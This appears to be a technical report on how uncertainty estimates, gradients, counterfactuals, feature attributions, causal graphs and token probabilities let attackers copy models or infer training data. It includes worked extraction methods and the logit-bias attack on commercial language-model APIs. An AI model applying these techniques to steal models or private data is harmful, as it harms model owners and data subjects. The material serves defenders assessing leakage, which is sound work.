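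The members' spread made little difference to accuracy. It improved calibration, but not in every case. When both CIFAR-100 students also trained on the ensemble's answers to extra pictures from another data set, the calibration error was 1.9% for the student that learned only the average and 5.6% for the one that also learned the spread. The clearest benefit was in recognising unfamiliar inputs, which matters to anyone who wants a copy that signals when its answers may be unreliable.

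These students saw the output of every member, which is far more than an interface would return. For a yes/no statement, though, two numbers are enough to train the same kind of student, because the Dirichlet distribution reduces to a beta distribution, which is defined by its mean and concentration. The mean is the probability, and the concentration is the aleatoric variance divided by the epistemic variance, which in the battery example is 0.0815/0.1156, or about 0.71. A summary can even work better than the full outputs. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) found that training on individual members' outputs converged poorly with many classes, and replaced them with a single Dirichlet distribution with the same statistics.

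Later work extends the approach to the kinds of output a scientific predictor might return. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020) covers predictions of quantities as well as classes, and *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a language model to reproduce both parts of a teacher's uncertainty. By contrast, Cui and Pei (2026) found in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that students trained on a single sampled answer per question vary too little in their answers, while separately trained students still differ from one another. Someone who copies a model using only its text output is therefore likely to lose some of its uncertainty.

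In an artificial example, Malinin and colleagues' student model assigned low epistemic uncertainty to inputs far from any training data, and they corrected this only by also training it on the ensemble's answers for such inputs. Someone copying a model's uncertainty would therefore need to query it on unfamiliar inputs as well as useful ones. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) points out that learning the spread of an ensemble's predictions is pointless if its members hardly disagree.

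A copier may be able to recover the division even if the owner leaves it out. If the predictor accepts compound statements, the copier can ask for the probability that two cells of the same type both pass. In the battery example that is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.6485, provided the cells are independent once the right theory is known. Subtracting 0.73² leaves 0.1156, exactly the epistemic variance. This works only if the predictor gives consistent answers to related statements, which a trained approximation may not. If the answers are consistent, including the division saves the copier one query per statement, so it leaks less additional information than it first appears to.

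### Where the training data were dense or thin

Epistemic uncertainty also reveals information about the training data. It is high when an input is unlike anything in the training set or comes from a region with few examples, and it falls as the training set gains relevant examples.

In a simple enough model, the division reveals the exact number of examples. Suppose a Bayesian predictor starts with all pass rates equally likely and is then updated on eight private tests of a new additive, six of which pass. Its probability that the next cell passes is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.7. Thirteen passes in 18 tests or 20 in 28 would give the same probability. But the variance splits into 0.1909 aleatoric and 0.0191 epistemic, a ratio of 10, and in this model the ratio is always the number of tests plus two. Anyone who sees the division as well as the probability can work out that there were eight tests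 and six passes.

A large neural network pools evidence from many related examples, so its division of uncertainty would give only a rough idea of how much data it had on a topic. Even that could be sensitive, because low epistemic uncertainty about an additive with no published tests would suggest that the owner has unpublished ones. But honest users want the same information, because they can use it to find where they would learn most from a new experiment.

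Dividing the uncertainty added to what the probabilities revealed for Malinin and colleagues' CIFAR-100 ensemble, but not for their CIFAR-10 ensemble. For CIFAR-100, total uncertainty ranked an unfamiliar scene above a familiar kind of picture 82.4% of the time, and epistemic uncertainty did so 88.4% of the time. For CIFAR-10, total uncertainty did so 94.5% of the time and epistemic uncertainty 94.4%. The researchers attribute the lack of a gain partly to the small amount of aleatoric uncertainty in the CIFAR-10 pictures, which leaves the two measures nearly the same. Scientific questions often involve a lot of chance, so the division would probably reveal more about coverage there than it did for CIFAR-10.

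The leak may extend to individual examples, since ensemble members usually disagree less on inputs they trained on than on new ones. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given example was in the training set. Karmakar and Basu ran one on their copy of the digit classifier and got 84.5% accuracy, close to the 88.0% they got on the target itself. But the examples from outside the training set were letters, so the attack may have done little more than distinguish letters from digits. The result is therefore better evidence of leakage about the kind of data the target trained on than about individual records. The copy was trained on labels alone, without any uncertainty output.

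## How much gradients, counterfactuals and causal explanations reveal

Splitting the uncertainty into parts adds one number to each answer about a yes/no statement. An explanation can add hundreds of numbers or very little, depending on its form. An input gradient gives the slope of the output, a counterfactual gives a nearby input with a different answer, a feature attribution scores each input's importance, and a causal explanation describes how the variables affect one another.

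### Input gradients

An input gradient gives how fast the output changes as each input feature changes. Users use it to see which features a prediction is most sensitive to. Some scientific models return gradients as results, such as the forces on a molecule's atoms, which are the negative gradient of its energy.

The gradient of a linear model reveals its weights. The two-feature battery model had a temperature weight of −0.99, a concentration weight of 1.00 and a constant of 0.99. At the baseline, its probability is 0.73, and the slope of the probability along each feature is p(1 − p) times that feature's weight, so the gradient is (−0.195, 0.197). Dividing the gradient by 0.73 × 0.27 recovers both weights, and the logit of 0.73 gives the constant. One answer containing the probability and gradient therefore reveals the whole model, which took three answers to recover from probabilities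 alone. For a model with 100 features, one such answer would still be enough, while probabilities alone would take 101.

One answer with a gradient contains 100 slopes and a probability, so it gives the copier as many numbers as 101 probability-only answers. Because the copier needs fewer requests, an owner who had set a query limit for this model assuming it returned only probabilities would have to make the limit about 100 times stricter. The copier still needs the probability to recover the weights, because the gradient alone gives only the ratios between them.

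Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer of h rectified linear units:

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h max(A_h·x, 0)

Each neuron has a list of incoming weights, A, and an outgoing weight, w. The gradient at any input is the sum of wA over the neurons active there, so when a neuron switches on or off, the gradient changes by that neuron's wA. The method moves along a random line, uses binary search to find each change, and subtracts the gradients on either side. This gives wA for every neuron, except for its sign. The method then finds the signs by solving 2h equations in the model's ordinary outputs, where h is the number of neurons.

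A copier that receives gradients needs on the order of h log h queries, where h is the number of neurons, regardless of the number of input features. With outputs alone, it needs at least on the order of d × h queries, where d is the number of features. For example, a network with 500 features and 100 neurons has 50,100 parameters. An answer containing one output and its 500 slopes supplies 501 numbers, so the copier needs at least 100 such answers. It would need at least 50,100 answers if each contained only an output.

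The proof assumes that the neurons' lists of incoming weights are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others. This excludes any network with more hidden neurons than input features. The proof also assumes that the network has no constant terms and that the copier can submit any real numbers and get exact gradients back. Milli and colleagues left open whether the result holds for deeper networks. They showed that the same method works without a gradient field, because a copier can estimate each gradient from the outputs at nearby inputs. For these networks, then, a gradient field cuts the number of queries by a factor of about d, the number of input features, but a copier could get the same information from exact outputs.

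In their experiments, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target's gradients, much as one would train it to match labels. Oksuz and colleagues report that a copy of a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold, with a lower accuracy target. Ten gradients of a 784-pixel picture contain at least 7,840 numbers, so part of the hundredfold reduction comes from the size of each answer. These comparisons are also with labels, so adding gradients to an interface that already returns probabilities would probably help an attacker less.

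Gradients also help when the copier has no suitable inputs to send. In data-free extraction, the copier trains a second network, the generator, to produce inputs for which the copy and the target give different outputs. Training the generator requires knowing how that difference changes as the input changes, which depends on the target's gradient. If the API doesn't return gradients, the copier estimates this by shifting each generated input slightly in a random direction and querying again.

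*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) used the returned gradients instead. After 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the copy reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for a copy made without gradients. According to Oksuz and colleagues, who cite a later version of the paper, the attack with gradients needed 2.5 million queries to reach the 81.1% accuracy that the older attack reached at 20 million.

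Skipping the estimation queries explains little of this eightfold difference, because it saves only one query in seven. Most of the gain probably comes from the gradients being exact, since an estimate from a single random direction captures little of a gradient in 3,072 dimensions. The budgets are still very large, and they may be understated. Miura and colleagues restarted any run in which the copy's accuracy was still below 40% after 10 million queries, but a real attacker would also have to pay for the queries in those failed runs.

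Gradients that the owner has processed for readability can be less useful to someone copying the model. Oksuz and colleagues note that two such processing methods, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, helped the attack on simpler images but were less effective on CIFAR-10.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation for the battery might be that the cell would have failed at 52 °C. Users like these explanations because they show what to change, but they also give a copier a point on the boundary between the two answers. Finding one such point by repeated halving takes about 20 queries if the API returns only labels.

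A single nearest counterfactual also labels a whole region around the original input. For any type of model, if the closest input with a different answer is at distance r, every input closer than r must get the same answer as the original.

For a linear model, one counterfactual can be enough to find the boundary. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, proved that whether one is enough depends on how the interface measures distance. In the battery model, the boundary is the line on which the logit is zero. Its closest point to the baseline, by straight-line distance, has a temperature of 0.495 and a concentration of −0.50. The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so the two changes are in the same ratio as the two weights, −0.99 to 1.00. The copier therefore knows the direction of the boundary and one point on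 it.

If the interface instead minimises the sum of the changes, only the concentration moves, because its weight is slightly larger. If it minimises the largest change, both features move by the same amount. Neither result reveals the ratio of the weights, so the copier has to collect enough boundary points to determine the line. The table compares the options for a linear model with 100 features.

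| What each answer contains | Queries | What the copier recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Label | about 2,000 | The boundary, approximately |
| Probability | 101 | The whole model |
| Probability and gradient | 1 | The whole model |
| Label and nearest counterfactual, by straight-line distance | 1 | The boundary |
| Label and nearest counterfactual, by total or largest change | 101 | The boundary |

An API that returns a probability and the nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance reveals a whole logistic regression model in a single answer. The counterfactual shows the direction of the weights, and the probability is then enough to work out their scale.

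Otto and colleagues also studied robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough past the boundary that small changes don't reverse the answer. They found that a copier who knows the safety margin needs twice as many queries with these. But the extra queries are for labels, and the formula uses the label of the original input. Most interfaces would return that label with the explanation anyway, so the doubling may disappear in practice.

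These proofs assume exact counterfactuals and a linear target. For other models, a copier can train on the counterfactuals as extra data. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) defines an attack in which each query yields two labelled examples, the input and its counterfactual. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes this as halving the number of queries. The counterfactual is also more informative than a random example because it lies close to the decision boundary.

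Oksuz and colleagues report that a copy of a model predicting income from census data reached about 93% fidelity after 1,000 queries, although the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. Even without that knowledge, the attack could outperform an ordinary one that had eight times as many labels and knew the full distribution. Returning several varied counterfactuals per query improved the copy further, which creates a tradeoff for the model's owner because honest users also benefit from having several options.

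The counterfactual lies close to the target model's boundary, but the original input may be far from it, so a copy trained on these pairs can place its own boundary almost anywhere between the two points. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) addressed this in *DualCF* by also requesting the counterfactual of the counterfactual, which lies just across the boundary, on the original input's side. These two counterfactuals closely bracket the boundary, and Oksuz and colleagues report that using both made extraction more efficient than using one.

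In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) moved from approximate copies to exact ones for decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees. Both kinds of model divide the inputs into boxes and give the same answer throughout each box. The copier queries the centre of a region and asks for the nearest counterfactual inside it. If the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), the model must have a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. The copier splits the region there and repeats the process on each part. When a region contains no counterfactual, the model gives the same answer throughout it.

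The copier can be certain that the finished copy is functionally equivalent to the target. In the worst case, a model with ten thresholds on each of three features forms a three-dimensional chessboard of 1,331 boxes, and the copier has to visit them all. Six such features could give about 1.8 million boxes. The targets in the experiments were easier to copy, and the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method for trees, which relies on a distinctive value for each group of inputs. For random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest.

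This attack requires an interface that returns the nearest counterfactual within any region the user chooses. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that deployed interfaces rarely do this. But an interface that let users fix some features and set ranges for the others would come close, and scientists might well ask for one.

Returning approximate counterfactuals would block exact reconstruction but could help attackers who copy the model by ordinary training. Khouna and colleagues ran the two training attacks with each kind of counterfactual and got better copies from the approximate ones. They suggest this is because the approximate counterfactuals were more varied and did not always lie right next to the boundary.

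An owner should also check where the counterfactuals come from. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that some example-based explanation methods return actual training records. Such an interface could reveal unpublished measurements even if nobody copied the model.

### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP assigns each feature its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. LIME sorts each numerical feature into bins, then fits a simple model to the target's behaviour near one input. Its output therefore includes the edges of a bin as well as a score, for example "temperature between 42 and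 50 °C: −0.3".

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday used both methods in *AUTOLYCUS* (2023). Their attack requests explanations for a few known inputs, changes the features with the highest scores and queries the model with the altered inputs. It then trains a copy on everything collected. They concluded that explanations let an attacker build accurate copies of simple models with few queries. For a logistic regression on breast cancer data, 100 queries were enough to make a copy highly similar to the original. The attack did less well on complex trees, and scores for individual pixels helped little in copying image models.

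*AUTOLYCUS* tested the attack as a whole, so its results don't show how much the explanations contributed. To find out, Magara and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately. They used six tabular data sets and five types of model, 30 combinations in all, and allowed 1,000 queries for each, except with the small breast cancer set, where they allowed 100. They also criticised *AUTOLYCUS* for training several copies and reporting the one that agreed best with the target on the test data, which makes the attack look more reliable than it is. Magara and colleagues averaged over the copies and retrained the targets on ten different splits of the data.

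They first replaced the explanation's top-ranked features with randomly chosen ones. Fidelity hardly changed on average, though it should have fallen if the ranking were useful. Compared with random choice, the SHAP ranking changed fidelity by −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35) and the LIME ranking by −0.64 points (−2.53 to +1.18). Individual results varied widely. The SHAP ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree that classified mushrooms and lowered it by 11.2 points for a logistic regression on the same data.

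Using LIME's bin edges to choose new feature values, instead of taking a fixed step from the current value, raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average. The gain was between 15 and 41 points on a data set that matches seven soil and weather readings to 17 crops.

But by default LIME places its edges at the quartiles of the background data, which divide each feature's values into four equal groups, so the edges depend on the data and not on the model. Magara and colleagues calculated quartiles from the attacker's own data and compared them with the service's edges in the 12 combinations where edges had clearly helped. The service's edges were no better, with an average difference of −0.7 points. For the crop model that gained 40.9 points from the service's edges, edges calculated from a single example of each crop gave 40.7.

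The table shows the average fidelity over all 30 combinations and the result for that crop model, a logistic regression.

| Attack | Average fidelity | Crop model |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, no bin edges | 68.8% | 38.9% |
| Service's ranking, no bin edges | 69.6% | 39.5% |
| Service's ranking and bin edges (*AUTOLYCUS*) | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| Random features, attacker's own bin edges | 76.8% | 82.3% |
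| Attacker's own bin edges and a better search (CUTPURSE) | 80.1% | 91.6% |

The fourth row shows that withholding the bin edges no longer protects the crop model once the attacker calculates them. The marginal leakage from the edges is therefore almost zero for a copier who already has typical data. An owner who compared only the second and third rows would miss this and conclude that withholding the edges cut fidelity by half.

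They help more when the attacker lacks such data. When the attacker had examples from only six of the 17 crops, or four of the ten digits in a handwriting data set, the service's edges were better in all eight combinations tested, by 5.4 points on average. Someone copying a scientific predictor trained on private measurements might be in this position, because outsiders may not know what values are typical.

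The study covers default LIME and SHAP on simple tabular classifiers that also returned probabilities, and the copier knew which type of model to train. Magara and colleagues don't extend the conclusion to neural networks, other explanation methods or other settings. They also tested only the ranking of the scores, but the exact values can reveal much more. For a linear model with independent features, the exact Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A copier who changes every feature by a known amount between two queries can therefore calculate all the weights from the changes in the Shapley values, even for 100 features.

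Attributions can also help extraction when the copy learns to reproduce them. Oksuz and colleagues single out a study by Yan and colleagues as a relatively clean comparison, because Yan's team trained similar copies with and without the target's explanations, which were maps of the important parts of each picture. The explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 points for handwritten digits and 1.53 for clothes, but by up to 9.25 for CIFAR-10 and 7.45 for CIFAR-100. Another experiment used NCI109, a set of chemical compounds represented as graphs of atoms and bonds. Explanations that marked the important parts of each graph raised fidelity by 11.6 points. Of these results, this one is the closest to a scientific predictor, but the gain varied with the type of network and explanation.

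### Causal explanations

A causal explanation shows which variables affect which. It can be a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Such an explanation can greatly reduce the number of quantities that someone copying the model has to find.

Suppose ten yes/no variables describe a battery test, including whether the additive is present, whether the temperature is high, whether a stable film forms and whether the cell keeps its capacity. Their joint distribution gives the probability of each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. These probabilities add up to 1, so it takes 1,023 numbers to specify them all.

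Now suppose the interface returns a causal graph in which each variable has at most two direct causes, called its parents. The parents of the film, for instance, are the additive and the temperature. Describing the film then takes four numbers, one for each combination of its parents' values. Ten variables need at most 40 numbers, and in fact only 35, because a graph without loops must have one variable with no parents, which needs one number, and another with at most one parent, which needs at most two. If the predictor answers questions such as "how likely is a stable film with the additive at high temperature?", a copier could get the whole distribution in 35 queries. For thirty variables, the joint distribution takes over a billion numbers to describe without the graph, but at most 120 with it.

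An explanation may contain these numbers as well as the graph. The explanation in the earlier battery example included them for one hidden variable, the film. Most variables have four combinations of parent values, so if each answer listed the relevant probability for all ten variables, the copier would need at least four answers, but possibly not many more.

These counts overstate how much the graph reveals. A copier would not need to measure 1,023 numbers one at a time, because a trained copy generalises from far fewer. The copier may also know much of the graph from published research, or work out parts of it by testing which variables change the probabilities of others. In a field where the mechanisms are well known, releasing the graph could reveal almost nothing more. It would reveal the most where the graph is itself the discovery, and there the owner might care more about the graph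 than about the model.

The reduction also depends on whether the target's probabilities follow the graph. If the system produces its answer by one process and a plausible graph by another, the 35 numbers describe the graph and not the target. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by using the probabilities of its explanatory statements to compute the final answer. Because the answer would then depend on the explanation, the explanation would be useful for copying the system as well as auditing it.

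A single answer about an intervention can show which of two variables causes the other, which no number of ordinary probabilities for those variables can do. Suppose a stable film forms in 80% of cells, and resistance stays low in 90% of cells with the film and 20% of cells without it. Overall, resistance stays low in 76% of cells. These figures would be the same whether the film kept the resistance low or low resistance helped the film to form. The copier then asks how often resistance would stay low if an engineer applied the film to every cell. The answer is 90% if the film is the cause and 76% if it is the effect. The copier needs this answer if the copy is meant for designing new cells, but not if it will only predict the behavior of untouched ones.

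All of this is arithmetic, not experimental evidence. Oksuz and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026, and their list of the explanations used in attacks includes no causal graphs, answers about interventions, or reasoning traces from language models. The graphs in the NCI109 experiment showed the structure of molecules, not causes. An owner who plans to return causal explanations would have to measure the leakage on their own system.

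### Whether any kind of explanation is safe

Oksuz and colleagues found that no kind of explanation is uniformly unsafe. They drew on 13 studies of extraction, nine of membership inference and four of attacks that reconstruct private inputs, with one study counted twice. The risk depends on exactly what the interface returns, how the attacker gets it, what the owner wants to protect and what the attacker already knows.

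The same kind of explanation can be harmful in one setting and nearly harmless in another. One attack used the distance to the nearest counterfactual to guess which records a model had been trained on. On one set of credit data, it found 5.1% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. With several other combinations of data and method, it did little better than chance. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that detail adds risk when it preserves the particular information an attack needs. The results for processed gradients also show that more detail does not always increase leakage.

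Some risk remains even if an API stops returning explanations. In one study of image models, an attacker who constructed explanations from the model's predictions still gained part of the advantage that real explanations provide. Adding noise to explanations may stop one attack but barely affect another.

Explanations can also reveal a user's input. In a linear model, anyone who knows a feature's weight and average can calculate the value the user submitted from the feature's exact Shapley value. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study that reconstructed users' inputs from Shapley reports produced with services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. A chemist who published the explanation of a prediction could therefore reveal an unpublished recipe. Limiting queries would not prevent this, because the attacker needs the chemist's report, not another answer about the recipe. The model's owner would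 have to control who can see stored explanations and warn users before they share them.

The survey by Oksuz and colleagues did not aim to be exhaustive, and it includes their own attack. Most of the evidence comes from tabular and image data. They found little mature work on text or language-model interfaces, which are the closest to a predictor that reads and explains statements in words.

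## Language-model predictors: token probabilities and written reasoning

A predictor that reads and explains statements in words would probably be a language model. Its API can return the probability of each token the model writes and the reasoning it writes before its answer. Both give someone copying the model material that a simple classifier doesn't produce.

### Generating text and scoring text

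A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary (about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4), converts the logits into probabilities, picks a token, and adds it to the text. APIs that share these probabilities usually return only the few largest, as logarithms called logprobs.

Some interfaces return probabilities only for text the model writes. A scoring interface accepts text from the user and returns the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Scoring takes little compute because the model can process the whole text in one pass.

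Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to write particular words, not how likely its claim is to be true. If a target model would write "the cell passes" 40% of the time and "the cell survives" 33% of the time, and both mean the same thing, neither number is its probability that the cell passes. The two kinds of probability are closest when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", but even then the probability of "yes" is calibrated only if the owner's training made it calibrated.

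Scoring is valuable to a copier because it gives feedback on the copy's own attempts. Suppose the copy answers the battery question with "The film dissolves at 45 °C, so the cell fails", and the copier submits that sentence to the target. With invented numbers, and whole words standing in for tokens, part of the result might be:

| Token | Copy's probability | Target's probability | Logarithm of target's divided by copy's |
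|---|---|---|---|
| dissolves | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| fails | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

The large negative number shows where the copy went wrong. Training then makes "dissolves" less likely at that point and leaves the rest of the sentence almost unchanged. A single grade for the whole answer would show only that something in it was wrong.

The word "fails" gets no penalty even though the target's own answer is "yes", because a cell whose film has dissolved probably does fail. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a technical article by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows a real case. A small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The larger model's scores penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer that followed.

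Without a scoring interface, the same feedback takes many more queries. If the API lets users supply the beginning of an answer and returns the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, the copier needs one query per token, or 200 for a 200-token answer. The copier sees the probability of the copy's token only if that token is among the few the API returns. If the API returns only sampled text, estimating a probability of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 290 samples, and the copier would have to repeat this for every token.

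The Scientist AI Predictor would be a kind of scoring interface, because the user supplies a statement and the system returns the probability that it is true. If a copy wrote an explanation containing ten statements, the copier could submit each one. This would give fewer numbers than token scoring, but each would estimate whether a statement is true. The statement "the cell fails", submitted by itself, would get a probability of 0.27, so the mistaken conclusion would no longer go undetected. The copy and the target also wouldn't need to divide text into the same tokens, as a direct comparison of token probabilities requires. An owner who returns no token probabilities may therefore still give detailed feedback on a copy's work.

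### What the final layer gives away

Token probabilities can also reveal some of a language model's parameters. The model's earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The final layer multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get the logits. The length of the hidden state, called the hidden dimension, is much smaller than the vocabulary.

In a tiny example model, the hidden state has two numbers, a and b, and the four tokens have the logits a, b, a + b and a − b. One prompt gives the logits (1, 0, 1, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1, −1). A third gives (2, 3, 5, −1), which is twice the first answer plus three times the second. Any other prompt the copier tries will also give a linear combination of the first two answers. The number of linearly independent answers therefore equals the hidden dimension, which is two here.

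*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applied this to real models. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, slightly more than 2,048 complete sets of logits were enough to show that the hidden dimension is 2,048. Because real logits contain small rounding errors, the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the size of successive independent components instead of requiring exact combinations. They found 757 dimensions for GPT-2 Small, which has 768, and a closer look showed that the model effectively uses only 757.

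The same data reveal the final matrix up to multiplication by an invertible square matrix. If the inverse of that square matrix is applied to the hidden state, every logit stays the same, so a copier can't tell the versions apart. Networks of rectified linear units have a similar ambiguity in the scale of their neurons.

Commercial APIs did not return all the logits, but several returned the top five logprobs and offered a logit bias, a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers could read about four new logits per query by using this setting to raise tokens into the top five. Reading all the logits for one prompt would take about 25,000 queries with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but finding the hidden dimension requires only somewhat more logits per prompt than there are dimensions.

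With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models. The table gives the cost of the queries.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

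OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers did not extract the matrices whose extraction costs they estimated.

The final matrix is a small part of a model, so the attack did not give anyone a working copy. For LLaMA 7B, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the matrix has 131 million entries, or about 2% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer, because the earlier layers are not linear, and no immediate practical use for the matrix. A competitor can estimate the model's rough size from the hidden dimension.

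The exact extraction methods for networks of rectified linear units don't work on commercial language models. These models take words as inputs, contain components that the methods cannot handle, and return numbers of limited precision.

After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. The proposed remedies included removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that combine logit bias with logprobs. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped users from combining logprobs with an option that repeated their prompt, which had let them score text they supplied.

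Withholding logprobs while keeping the logit bias would have been a weaker remedy, because a user could still find how much bias each token needed to become the model's choice. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API also returned the top five logprobs. Each setting had looked harmless by itself, so providers need to include input settings as well as output fields when they test combinations.

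This attack needs more outputs per prompt than the model has hidden dimensions. A predictor that returns one probability, or one for each of five possible answers to a fixed question, gives far too few outputs. Its answers to many different questions may still follow a pattern.

### Low rank across many questions

A table could have 1,000 descriptions of experiments as rows and 1,000 possible continuations as columns, with each cell containing the log probability of that continuation after that description. If the table has rank 20, every row is a linear combination of the same 20 rows. Someone who knows 20 suitable rows and 20 suitable columns can then calculate the rest, so 39,600 entries determine all one million.

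Measurements on modern language models suggest that tables of this kind have approximately low rank. Starting from this finding, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this property by querying its logits. The result covers whole sequences of text, not just the final layer. They believe it is the first such guarantee for a generative model that plausibly describes modern language models.

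They assumed logit queries because models of low logit rank can be very hard to learn from examples alone. One such model takes a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether a secret set of positions contains an odd number of ones, with occasional random errors. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the secret positions from random strings and the model's answers. But a copier who chooses the strings can find them by changing one position at a time and checking whether the answer flips. If the errors were independent, repeated text answers would also be enough, so the copier's advantage in this example comes more from choosing the strings than from seeing the logits.

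For an owner, the theorem is mainly a warning about where research could lead. It describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, but doesn't give how many queries it would take to copy any particular commercial model. Low-rank approximation also leaves errors, which can grow when a copier calculates many unseen entries from a few known ones. Whether a calibrated scientific predictor's probabilities would have low rank is a separate empirical question. An owner could test this before release by building such a table from the predictor's answers and checking how many rows are needed to reconstruct the rest.

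### Training on text and training on probabilities

Most people who copy a language model would train a second model instead of solving for the original's parameters. The usual method is to collect the target's answers and train the copy to predict each token in them, so that every token serves as a hard label. Thinking Machines Lab points out that this aims at the same result as training on the full probabilities, because the text is an unbiased sample from them. Training on the probabilities directly removes the sampling noise.

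Another weakness of training on the target's text, which more samples don't fix, is that the copy learns only from situations that arise in the target's good answers. When the copy is used, it makes early mistakes that the target never makes, then has to continue from text unlike anything in its training. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the copy write its own answers and training it on the target's score for each token, which requires an API that can score text supplied by the caller.

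Thinking Machines Lab tested the method on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. Training on a different reasoning model's answers to 400,000 prompts had brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of mathematics contest problems. On-policy distillation, which scores the copy's own attempts, then raised it to 70% in about 150 training steps, using roughly 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that reaching 70% with text alone would have required about two million prompts. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used about one-ninth as much computing if the text already existed, and about one-thirtieth as much if someone first had to generate it.

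These ratios make the value of the probabilities look more precisely known than it is. The company extrapolated the two-million-prompt figure from the earlier part of the curve and never trained on that many prompts. The method also changed both who wrote the training text and the feedback on it, so the saving doesn't measure how much extra information the scores alone leak.

A student model can learn from text it writes itself through reinforcement learning, which gives each attempt one grade, or through distillation, which gives each token a score. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach the same model as it was before that training. The student caught up with its teacher in seven to ten times fewer steps than reinforcement learning had taken, using 50 to 100 times less computing. Distillation was more efficient partly because the teacher had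 already found a good way to solve the problems, whereas reinforcement learning had to search for one.

The Qwen3 Technical Report had earlier made a similar comparison. Reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on the AIME problems from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of graphics-processor time. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model started at 55.6% and reached 61.3% with reinforcement learning and 63.3% with distillation. Distillation's lead there was only two points, though it still used about a tenth of the processor time.

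The number of different questions a user asks is a poor guide to how much the user has learned from scoring. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a student model on a single calculus problem. The student wrote 5,120 attempts, the teacher scored each one, and the student came close to the teacher's level on the AIME problems. The owner of a scoring interface should count the tokens it scores, because a limit on distinct questions would have counted all these attempts as one question.

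Other developers have adopted the technique for their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which learned from the token-level feedback of more than ten specialised teacher models. Someone trying to copy a model can therefore use well-tested methods and published code.

In on-policy distillation, token scores can strengthen or suppress what the copy already writes, but they can't teach it a fact that it never states. If the target scientific predictor has learned of an unpublished additive that the copy never mentions, the copier would first need text from the target that contains the fact. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* also found that the method depends on whether the student and teacher reason in compatible ways, and on whether the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training did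 not provide. A copier whose starting model reasons very differently from the target may gain little from the scores.

A text-only method can reproduce some of the benefit. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the target's scores with those of a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the target's answers from the copy's. The copy writes an answer, the discriminator gives the whole answer one score, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The discriminator keeps learning as the copy improves.

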